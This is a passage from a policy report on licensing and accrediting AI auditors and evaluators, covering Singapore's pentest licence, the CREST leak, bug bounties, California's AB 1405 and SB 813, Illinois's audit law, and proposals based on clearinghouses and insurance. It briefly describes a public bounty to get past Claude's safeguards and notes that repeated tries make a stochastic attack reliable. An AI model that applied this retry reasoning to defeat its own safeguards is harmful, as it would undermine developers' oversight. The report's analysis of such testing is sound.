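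Singapore's licence is legally the strictest of these credentials, since selling penetration tests without one is a crime, yet for its first four years it required no proof of skill. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) explains that the agency wanted to regulate lightly, "with no quality requirements imposed on licensees at the outset". It checked whether the people in charge were "fit and proper", based on matters such as criminal convictions and financial soundness. That check makes sense for people who will have access to a client's secrets, but it does much less to help customers who know less about the service than the sellers do, which was another of the scheme's stated aims. The original fee was $500 for an individual and $1,000 for a business, according to the agency's *CSA Kicks Off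 Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022).

The agency defined the scope narrowly. A firm needs a licence to break through a client's defences, but not if it only scans the client's network for flaws. People who test without charging are exempt. During consultation, some firms worried that a confidentiality condition would stop them from warning the public about flaws in other companies' products. The agency limited the condition to information about the client. A law on AI evaluators would need a similar limit, because a tester working for one developer may find an attack that also works on other developers' models.

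The requirements have since grown, and licensees have until the end of December 2026 to get a certificate for their own cyber security. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) reports that small firms and freelancers objected to the burden and asked for a simpler route. The agency promised to study the idea but kept the deadline and the standard. It did drop a separate data protection certificate after testers said they handled little personal data. The cyber security certificate should make it harder for criminals to steal clients' secrets from a testing firm, but a firm that protects its own systems well may still be bad at finding weaknesses in its clients' systems.

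### The leaked CREST notes

In August 2020, someone posted hundreds of files on GitHub and Dropbox, some of which contained notes on CREST's exams. The files carried the branding of NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member. The Computing article *NCC Group's internal training data* quotes a line promising a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

CREST updated the exams and appointed an investigator with no ties to the industry, who interviewed 22 people. Muncaster, in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, reports that 25 of about 400 files caused concern. The inquiry found that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014 NCC staff or candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements by discussing the exams or writing notes on them afterwards. CREST held NCC "vicariously responsible" as their employer.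 It imposed new security and process requirements on the firm but decided the breaches did not meet the threshold for expulsion. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*.

NCC Group (2021) stressed that the inquiry found no evidence that the firm knew of the breaches or that any candidate gained an unfair advantage. CREST saw no anomalies that pointed to cheating, but this is limited evidence that no candidate benefited. A candidate who has memorised the tasks may score much like one who has prepared well, and the events were at least six years old.

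CREST's independence was also open to question. Its British chair was a director at NCC, though the chair stepped aside from the case. The panel that considered the investigator's findings consisted of NCC's industry peers, elected by CREST's member firms. CREST points out that all members pay the same fee, so losing a large firm would cost it no more than losing a small one. But outsiders could not check how the panel had weighed the evidence, because CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential to protect witnesses (The Register, *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam*, 2021).

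### Whether certified testers find more

There is very little evidence on whether any of these credentials predicts better testing. No published study appears to have compared how many flaws certified and uncertified penetration testers find in the same systems. Such an experiment would be fairly simple, since researchers could plant the flaws themselves.

The closest evidence comes from a study of people reading code to find security flaws. Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. The study was small, and reading code is a different skill from breaking into a network, but the result casts doubt on using years of experience as an entry requirement.

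Buyers may also need help with what happens before and after the simulated attack. William Knowles, Alistair Baron and Tim McGarr (2016) interviewed 54 people in and around the testing industry and found that much of the confusion arose when firms agreed on the scope and reported the results. Two equally skilled testers could sell very different services under the same name. A standard contract and report might fix that without excluding any testers from the work.

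### Paying for the flaw

Bug bounties don't require anyone to decide who is qualified. A company publishes rules about which systems people may attack, and pays the first person to report each genuine flaw. According to The Cyber Post, Singapore doesn't require the participating hackers or the organisers to hold a licence.

Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner (2013) studied the bug bounty programmes for two web browsers. Over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, less than $1,200 each on average. These made up 28% of the vulnerabilities that Google fixed and announced in that period. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox. Both programmes compared well with the cost of employing full-time security researchers, though the companies still needed staff to find the remaining flaws.

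Companies can judge a security tester's report without relying on credentials because they can reproduce the result. An engineer at the company follows the steps in the report, and the attack either works or fails, regardless of the tester's education. Finding the flaw may take weeks, but checking it often takes only an hour or so.

Bug bounties fail when reports take too much work to check. The open-source project curl, which a huge number of programs use to transfer data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after its small team spent too much time on worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Limiting who may submit could help, though the requirement might be a record of valid reports rather than a formal credential.

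A company that runs a bug bounty also decides what to pay and what to publish. In 2016 Uber used its bounty programme to pay $100,000 to hackers who had stolen data on about 57 million people, and had them sign confidentiality agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. A bounty covers only the systems that the company lets outsiders attack. The company normally promises not to sue outsiders who follow its rules, a protection that independent AI researchers often lack.

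Some AI testing fits this pattern. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the safeguards on a version of its model Claude, with rewards of up to $20,000. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels. Random variation in a model's answers makes an attack harder to check, but a checker can repeat it. If an attack works 30% of the time, 20 tries give a better than 99.9% chance of at least one success.

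A bug bounty can't reliably show that a system is secure. If six months pass without a report, the system may be secure, or the reward may have been too small to attract skilled testers. A penetration testing contract at least pays someone to examine the tedious parts. A developer faces the same problem when it wants to know whether its model is unable to help build a weapon. No outsider can demonstrate that inability by submitting a prompt, so the developer has to trust its evaluators or first test them on a model whose dangerous abilities are already known to the people running the test.

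## The first laws on AI auditors: California, Illinois and Virginia

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, requires a state agency to draw up criteria for IVOs, the auditors it considers expert in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires auditors to prove their skill on a model whose dangers the examiners already know. Illinois enacted a law in July that mainly covers the auditors' customers, requiring large developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028.

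When California's legislators voted on their two bills on AI auditors in August, no state law required an independent audit of an AI system, according to the staff analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Several earlier bills, including the one that became the 2025 law on frontier models, had contained such a requirement, but legislators removed it before passing them.

### Which audits the register covers

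AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without registering with the Government Operations Agency.

The 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, an AI auditor who checks whether the company ran those tests would be conducting a covered audit. A biologist who runs the tests probably would not be, because the biologist examines the model and not the company's controls. The answer is less clear if the biologist also reports that the company's safeguards meet its framework.

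The law doesn't define "audit", and it has no exemption for unpaid work. A university group might have to register before checking a company's compliance for free, whereas Singapore lets people test networks without a licence if they don't charge. The law might also stop companies' own staff from checking compliance. Its ban applies to any "person", but it defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", which doesn't obviously describe an employee checking an employer's controls. Legislators presumably didn't intend to outlaw in-house compliance teams, and the agency can clarify this by regulation before 2029. It should do so, because American lawyers used similarly vague definitions of legal practice to drive out competitors.

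### What a registrant must file

An applicant gives its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure, which must refer to the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. It may black out trade secrets. The agency publishes all this and issues a registration number.

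AB 1405 requires no exam, degree or minimum experience, and nothing in it allows the agency to turn away an applicant who files the information and pays the fee. It is therefore mandatory registration, even though its ban on unregistered work can sound like licensing. It should avoid credentialism like the extra year of college required of accountants, but it also does not screen out incompetent auditors when they register.

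Customers may not realise this. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must display their registration numbers in all their advertising, but they don't have to include the disclaimer there.

The fee could matter more than the paperwork. The agency estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, though that estimate appears to predate the final amendments. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the register. If fees covered $5 million and 100 auditors registered, each would pay an average of $50,000 a year. A large firm could easily afford that, but it would exclude most academics who audit companies alongside their university work. The legislature could subsidise the register, or the agency could charge small auditors less.

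### Rules for doing the work

Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few such standards exist for frontier models. Their reports must cover the scope and results of the audit, the evidence behind the results, and any gaps in the access or information they received. Disclosing these gaps is useful because a developer could otherwise withhold a model or key documents and still receive a report that looked complete.

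An auditor may not have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though ordinary payment from the audited company doesn't count as one. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The law addresses competence only after registration, and nobody checks an audit team before it starts work. The team's members must collectively have the knowledge and skills for the job, including any specialist expertise, which is close to what Chiodo recommends. Because the rule applies to the team as a whole, a skilled tester without a degree can work beside a biologist with one.

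States have often replaced mild rules with licensing by passing new laws, but California's agency can tighten its rules for registered auditors without one, because they must also follow any further standards it adopts on independence, competence or professional conduct. This power may not let the agency require an entry exam, but it could plausibly support a rule that every audit of biological safeguards include someone with a relevant doctorate. Such a rule would have much the same effect as an exam on who gets the work.

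### Complaints and removal

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's Attorney General, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

This system depends on complaints, and few people will be in a position to make a good one. The audit report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. A company has reason to complain about a harsh report but not about an undeservedly clean one, so strict auditors could attract more complaints than lenient ones. The law also does not provide for routine inspections like those the PCAOB carries out on accounting firms.

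An auditor's staff are the most likely source of useful complaints. The law bars auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, so an investigator could check a suspicious audit years later.

Customers will learn less about AI auditors than they can about financial advisers from BrokerCheck. The agency must keep misconduct reports and may share them with other state agencies, but it does not have to publish them. The law sets no waiting period before a removed auditor can register again. It also specifies no penalty for auditors who never register, so the state would have to rely on other laws to punish them.

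### Separate treatment for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but they can meet AB 1405's independence requirements by following their own profession's rules. These are the state's Accountancy Act and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' (AICPA) conduct code and standards for attestation, in which an accountant examines and reports on someone else's claims. Following these rules also satisfies the requirements for audit reports, provided the report covers the subjects the law specifies.

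The agency also handles complaints about accountants differently. If it decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and tells the agency what it found and did. The text is unclear on whether the agency can also remove the accountant from the register.

There is a sensible case for this arrangement. Covered audits concern internal controls, which accountants already examine for public companies. Their professional code has rules on independence and competence, and a second set could conflict with them for little benefit. Two investigations of the same complaint could also reach opposite conclusions. The Board of Accountancy can revoke an accountant's license to practice, which is a harsher sanction than removal from a register. By law, most of its members are not accountants, so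 it is less exposed to capture than most American licensing boards.

The law can also be read as favouring a profession with no special expertise in AI. The CPA exam doesn't test whether someone can tell a serious attempt to break a model's safeguards from a token one. The Enron audit and the cheating at KPMG and EY also show that the profession's rules don't guarantee independence or honesty.

The provisions on future standards support this second reading. Accountants who follow their own code count as meeting all the independence and competence rules, including any standards the agency adds later. If the agency later required a biologist on every audit of biological safeguards, a small AI audit firm would have to find one, but an accounting firm could argue that it already met the requirement by following the AICPA's general duty of competence. Each new standard could then give accountants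 an advantage over their rivals. Legislators could have avoided this by recognising the accountants' conflict-of-interest rules while applying the same competence standards to everyone.

Who wanted the exemption is unclear. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups argued that auditors should be certified, "standards-bound professionals". That description fits accountants better than anyone else now auditing AI, but the letter doesn't show that the groups asked for the exemption. CalMatters lists the Board of Accountancy among the bill's opponents but gives no dates, so the board may have objected to an earlier version without the exemption.

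### What changed before AB 1405 passed

Amendments made on 25 August 2026, five days before the final votes, added the provisions for accountants and rewrote much of the bill. The table compares the July 2025 version with the law.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits covered | Those a state statute requires from an independent auditor | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law |
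| Published methods | Enough detail for an outsider to judge them | References to the standards applied |
| Claims of accuracy | Documents that substantiate them | A description of their basis |
| Taking a job with the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned for individuals during the audit |
| Knowingly false statements in a report | Expressly banned | No express ban |
| Client's confidential information | Disclosure banned, with exceptions | No specific rule |
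| Start date | 2027 | 2029 |

The new definition of a covered audit made the bill apply to much more work, since the old definition would have covered almost none until the legislature required some audits. Other changes weakened the bill. A register that doesn't test auditors helps customers mainly through the information it publishes, and customers can learn more from a detailed description of an auditor's methods than from the name of a standard.

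*AB 1405*, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes 2025 amendments that tightened restrictions on movement between auditors and the companies they audit. The enacted law, however, bars an individual from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while working on its audit, so they may accept one the day after finishing. Someone who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be lenient, even if they never mention it. The leaks from the PCAOB to KPMG show how hoping for a job can affect conduct.

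The narrower ban still has a reasonable defence. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them move between companies, universities and testing organisations. If one audit barred them from working for a major employer for a year, some of the best candidates might refuse. A shorter ban, perhaps limited to the people who led the audit, could have kept some protection while deterring fewer candidates.

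### Voluntary designation under SB 813

SB 813 covers organisations that assess models' risks as well as compliance audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, so in early December 2026 the Government Operations Agency did not yet have to start work on it. The agency must produce its criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028, a year before the ban on unregistered auditors begins.

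The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires an applicant to submit evidence of its competence, along with the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, and manages conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

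In effect this is certification, because a developer doesn't have to hire an IVO and an evaluator without the designation can still test models. The strictest part of California's scheme therefore applies to people who check companies' controls, while testing for dangerous capabilities remains open to anyone. That seems right while nobody knows which credentials predict good testing. But the boundary between the two needs to be clearer. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but it also allows an organisation to become an IVO without conducting any.

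An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The 24 August version of SB 813 prohibited any financial dependence on the assessed company, but a late amendment two days afterward replaced that ban with permission to accept payment. The earlier wording might have disqualified any IVO that relied on developers' fees, and SB 813 provides no other source of money.

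The ban on results-based pay leaves most of the conflict of interest in place, because the developer still chooses its IVO and can pick another next time. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict because it wanted to keep Enron as a client. A market rate can also be a sign of bad work, as in Gujarat, where it was too low to pay for a proper audit.

The agency also has to convene working groups on standards and criteria, which must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts". Engineers at rival companies know the most about these models, and each has a reason to object to a standard that suits only the company proposing it. But the companies also share some interests, such as cheap tests that reveal little of their technology. Requiring safety experts is only a partial safeguard, because the law doesn't say that they must work outside the industry. The industry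 has less power than dentists had in North Carolina, because the groups only advise the state officials who make the decisions. But officials who can't judge a technical argument may still adopt whatever the engineers agree on.

### The legal shield and the missing commission

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep their clients' records. McNerney replaced the text a month later with a plan for the Attorney General to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. The certificate's effect in court then changed several times:

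- In March 2025 it was a defence. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could defeat the lawsuit by pointing to the certificate, unless it had intentionally done wrong.
- In May 2025 it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could overcome with evidence.
- By June 2026 the bill gave developers no such protection.
- In July 2026 legislators added the present wording, under which an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

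Removing the complete defence was probably the most important change to the bill. The defence would have been valuable to developers even if nobody believed the certificate, just as high credit ratings were valuable to insurers, so developers would have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Now a court can consider how good the audit was before giving it any weight.

Legislators also dropped a planned state commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member body that would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for companies that wanted to exceed it. Two members would have come from AI businesses, and one seat was for the president of the Board of Accountancy. A July amendment gave that seat to a practising accountant who would represent the profession.

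The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand AI in fields as different as healthcare and transport. The commission would also have cost an estimated tens of millions of dollars. Its removal on 24 August eliminated the seats reserved for interested parties, and the final version of SB 813 gives accountants no special role. Removing the commission also left the state without its own body to write standards, so the agency will have to rely more on standards that others have written and on methods that applicants propose.

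In the 2025 versions, a designation expired after three years, and the Attorney General could revoke it if new technology had made the organisation's methods obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted law has no fixed term and doesn't list either ground for revocation, although the agency could restore these useful details in its procedures. The agency should at least set an expiry date, because a method that worked on the models of 2028 may miss most of what matters in the models of 2031.

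### Who supported the bills, and who opposed them

Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, sponsored SB 813, arguing that private experts could update their standards faster than the government and that developers would compete to earn verification. Fathom also hoped that California's scheme would become a national standard in practice, which is plausible because occupational rules have tended to spread from state to state.

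Anthropic supported both bills. It wrote that IVOs could "check the homework" of AI developers, and that California should go further and require independent evaluation. Its June policy proposals, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, included exploring a licensing system for evaluators and using government or pooled money to keep them independent of any one developer. Such funding would reduce the conflict of interest more than anything in SB 813.

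Some AI auditors wanted the register. Shea Brown, founder of the AI audit firm BABL AI, testified for AB 1405, according to the firm. Practitioners have often campaigned for rules that keep out competitors, but this bill would exclude few people unless the fee is high. Established auditors may instead want a state register because it would make their trade look more respectable.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade body, opposed both bills. In its letter on SB 813, it argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before choosing who does the checking. It warned that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice, because a developer that skipped one might look careless in court. The alliance asked legislators to rule out using the lack of an audit as proof of negligence, but the final text has no such provision.

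The alliance also complained that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications. The bill didn't require applicants to have any particular experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. Requiring validated methods would be good because validation checks whether the tests work, but requiring a record of similar work would be a mistake in such a young field because it would shut out newcomers, as a similar requirement did in credit rating.

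OpenAI is not listed as a supporter or opponent of either bill. It belongs to the Business Software Alliance, along with Microsoft and EY, but a trade group's letter is poor evidence of what any one member thinks. OpenAI publicly supported the Illinois bill, which places heavier duties on developers than California's two laws do.

The Chamber of Commerce worried that separate Californian criteria would raise costs, especially for small businesses that had to satisfy several states. CalMatters' undated list of SB 813's opponents includes Consumer Attorneys of California and two groups that supported AB 1405, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and TechEquity Action. These three groups may have been objecting to the legal shield instead. By 30 August, legislative staff listed only the Business Software Alliance as opposed, and the Senate gave its final approval by 37 votes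 to none.

### Illinois requires the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law covers developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As in California, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Illinois also requires them to hire an independent third party each year to check whether they have complied.

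The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any important departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, explain the methods used and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. It must also list everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company publishes a summary, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report. Unlike California, Illinois therefore has a way to notice weak audits, as long as officials in those offices read the reports carefully.

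Illinois sets far fewer requirements for who may do the work. The California committee's summary of the bill, as the Illinois legislature passed it, includes no register, exam or minimum experience. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards under nearly that name, but people who audit frontier developers have no equivalent. A cautious company might therefore hire a large accounting firm, whose methods are easiest to defend under that wording, even if a specialist would find more problems.

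Developers select and pay their own auditors, as public companies do. A few very large developers will therefore decide which auditors gain experience, and regulators may later treat that experience as a qualification. Illinois's requirements largely mirror California's 2025 law, so a single audit could check a developer's framework against both. From 2029, an auditor doing this combined work would probably have to register in California, and a California designation as an IVO might help it win the contract.

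### Virginia and the White House

Virginia has moved more slowly. Its HB 797 provides for a study of licensing but does not create a licence. A study is an easy way to avoid a mistake that is hard to undo, since states seldom repeal licensing laws. It will be most useful if it gathers evidence on which auditors do good work. If the people conducting it only ask interested groups what they want, they will probably hear the same arguments made in California. Illinois's first mandatory audits will not take place until 2028, so an early study would have few results to examine.

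The White House accord of 29 September 2026 reportedly asks for outside assessment of AI models without defining who is qualified to do it. Unless the government later adds a definition, developers can choose assessors by their own criteria, and a less scrupulous developer can hire one it expects to be lenient.

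## Proposals to accredit AI evaluators

Several groups have proposed credentials to fill the gap that the White House accord left. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose audit firm sells AI assessments, calls for minimum qualifications for evaluators. Any scheme would also have to settle who chooses among the qualified evaluators.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Audit firms can already earn accreditation to assess AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Accredited firms check agents against AIUC-1, a standard published by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first to qualify, and Sensiba (2026), a Californian accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November. In October the accountants' institute, the AICPA, agreed to offer the certificate jointly with its own SOC 2 examination,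 which covers a company's controls over its information systems, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The package is for businesses worried about their own AI products, and a government could not use it to find out whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does cover such dangers. Most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused. Signatories promised to have outside evaluators test their most capable models for the gravest risks, unless a model is no riskier than a similar one already assessed. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The code has no exam or register, so developers decide who meets these criteria, under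 the supervision of the EU's AI Office. If a developer searches early and finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without an outside evaluator but must allow for the extra uncertainty. A public call lasting 20 working days would count as such a search.

Other schemes are still plans. In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for AI assurance, its term for measuring and reporting how trustworthy AI systems are. The government promised to bring together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, then a skills framework, and eventually a scheme to certify or register individual assessors. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

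*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes certificates for individuals, accreditation for organisations and a body to oversee both. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and AIUC, who know the work well, but some of their employers would be among the first to apply for accreditation. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms and assign them to developers.

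| | Frontier AI Auditing | Clearinghouse | British roadmap | EU code | AIUC-1 with SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | On paper | On paper | Government plan | Operating | Operating |
| Who qualifies | People and organisations | Audit firms | People | Evaluators, case by case | Audit firms |
| Entry criteria | Basic competence, plus specialties | Minimum federal benchmarks | Skills framework to come | Expertise, experience, security | AIUC's accreditation; a CPA licence for SOC 2 |
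| Who sets them | The field, then an oversight body | The clearinghouse | A consortium | The code; developers apply it | AIUC, the AICPA and state boards |
| Who pays the evaluator | Developers, until an alternative exists | Developers, through pooled fees | The client | The developer | The client |
| Rechecks | Inspections and repeat audits | Federal oversight | For the consortium to design | A fresh judgement by the developer | Peer review of SOC 2 work |
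| Loss of the credential | The oversight body revokes it | The clearinghouse withdraws it | For the consortium to design | The developer hires someone else | AIUC or a state board withdraws it |
| Who might not get one | People whose subject has no specialty | Firms that miss the benchmarks | Depends on the design | Newcomers with no testing record | For SOC 2, anyone outside a licensed accounting firm |

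### What the credential would test

Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, everyone would start with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) recommend similar "tracks" in *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They interviewed 15 people in and around AI assurance.

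Separate tracks should avoid the problem with the American software engineering licence, which required programmers to study fluid mechanics. A biologist could qualify to test for pathogen risks without learning to break into a network. But the basic certificate could become a similar obstacle if it were expanded to include whatever every established group thought important. Groves and colleagues' interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should award the credential.

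That disagreement matters because the people who write the criteria can favour skills they already have. The AICPA wants accountants to help develop the criteria for AI assurance, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. Deloitte, EY and PwC are building AI assurance services, which Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* describes as a significant new source of revenue.

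Customers badly want a signal of which evaluators to trust. In an interview published in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown of BABL AI names accreditation as the first thing to build, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". The same publication acknowledges that existing credentials often prove very little. None of the schemes yet has evidence that its entry criteria predict good evaluations.

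Rechecking evaluators is another weak point. The accountants' package includes quarterly retesting of the AI agent, but not of the people who assess it. For SOC 2 work, the AICPA relies on peer review by other accounting firms, the kind of check that Arthur Andersen passed around the time Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues suggest having another auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would expose carelessness, but two auditors can agree because both missed the same danger.

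An auditor's certificate also doesn't show how much the developer let the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade each audit separately, on a four-level scale. Level 1 matches the best current practice, which relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at levels 3 and 4. A highly qualified auditor working at level 1 could still miss something the company had hidden.

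### Who assigns the auditor

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit and impose a waiting period on people moving between developers and audit firms. They admit that these rules don't solve the problem of auditors wanting to be rehired, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

One answer is the clearinghouse. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Its main weakness is that joining is optional. Suppose the scheme costs $30 million a year and six developers each pay $5 million. If the two that most fear a bad report leave, the other four must each pay $7.5 million, and the companies that most need a strict auditor no longer have one. Governments could discourage developers from leaving by buying only from members.

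Assigning auditors neutrally also requires a neutral government. An administration could assign a hostile auditor to a developer it disliked, or a lenient one to an ally. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its offices.

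To make capture by one government or industry harder, Brundage and colleagues would model their oversight body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but let several governments appoint and remove its members. The body would have varied sources of funding and many members from outside both AI and auditing. However, Congress seems unlikely to give foreign governments a say over who may audit American companies, so a national body with a strong majority of outside members looks more achievable.

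### Regulatory markets

In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators instead of just testers. A government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license regulators that can show they have a way to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

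Supporters argue, much as Fathom did for SB 813, that private experts can keep up with the technology better than a government can. Dean Ball's proposal for government-approved independent verification organizations (IVOs) is similar. Connecticut has enacted a multiyear pilot in which its consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

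*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the legal think tank Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, creating the same conflict of interest as in company auditing. Hadfield's design addresses this because a lenient regulator's clients should miss the target, and the regulator would then lose its licence. This works for harms such as car crashes, which happen often enough to count.

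Judging regulators by outcomes works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose the government wants the chance that a developer's model contributes to a mass killing to be at most 1 in 10,000 per year. A strict regulator holds the risk to that level, while a lenient one lets it rise to 1 in 1,000. If each regulator has five clients for ten years, the strict one has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lenient one a 95% chance. The government would almost certainly see no difference between their records. It would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which is the task it hoped to delegate.

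### Letting insurers choose

AI Frontiers' essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire a strict evaluator. It has little reason to care about an evaluator's degree if someone without one predicts losses better. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) adds that liability grows automatically with the danger and lets companies find the cheapest safeguards.

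Insurers may demand more care than their customers would take on their own. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner has no financial reason to consider the neighbours' safety, but a company that insures the whole street does.

Insurers have an incentive to prevent losses only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It saves the public an average of $500 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion saves only $5 million a year, so it would not insist on the safeguard.

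Insurers may also refuse to sell the policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. This comparison is a weaker argument against requiring frontier developers to buy insurance, since a law could make those few companies open their records to insurers. But Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits ordinary business uses of AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier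 models.

Some supporters of insurance propose ways to bring in more capital. Trout (2024), who later joined AIUC, proposed a compulsory government scheme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based mainly on the computing power used. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which a government could require as a condition of a developer's licence. Investors would put up money as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose the collateral if a defined disaster occurred. Either scheme could cover larger losses than an ordinary insurer would. Investors and officials would still need someone to estimate the danger. A fee based on computing power would also give developers no discount for better safeguards.

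AIUC already combines some of these roles, since its business covers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. If it has to pay when a certified agent fails, it has a reason to keep its standard strict. But it also gains from selling more certificates, which gives it a reason to loosen the standard. Outsiders will not know which motive is stronger until there are enough claims to compare with the audits.

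### Who would be left out

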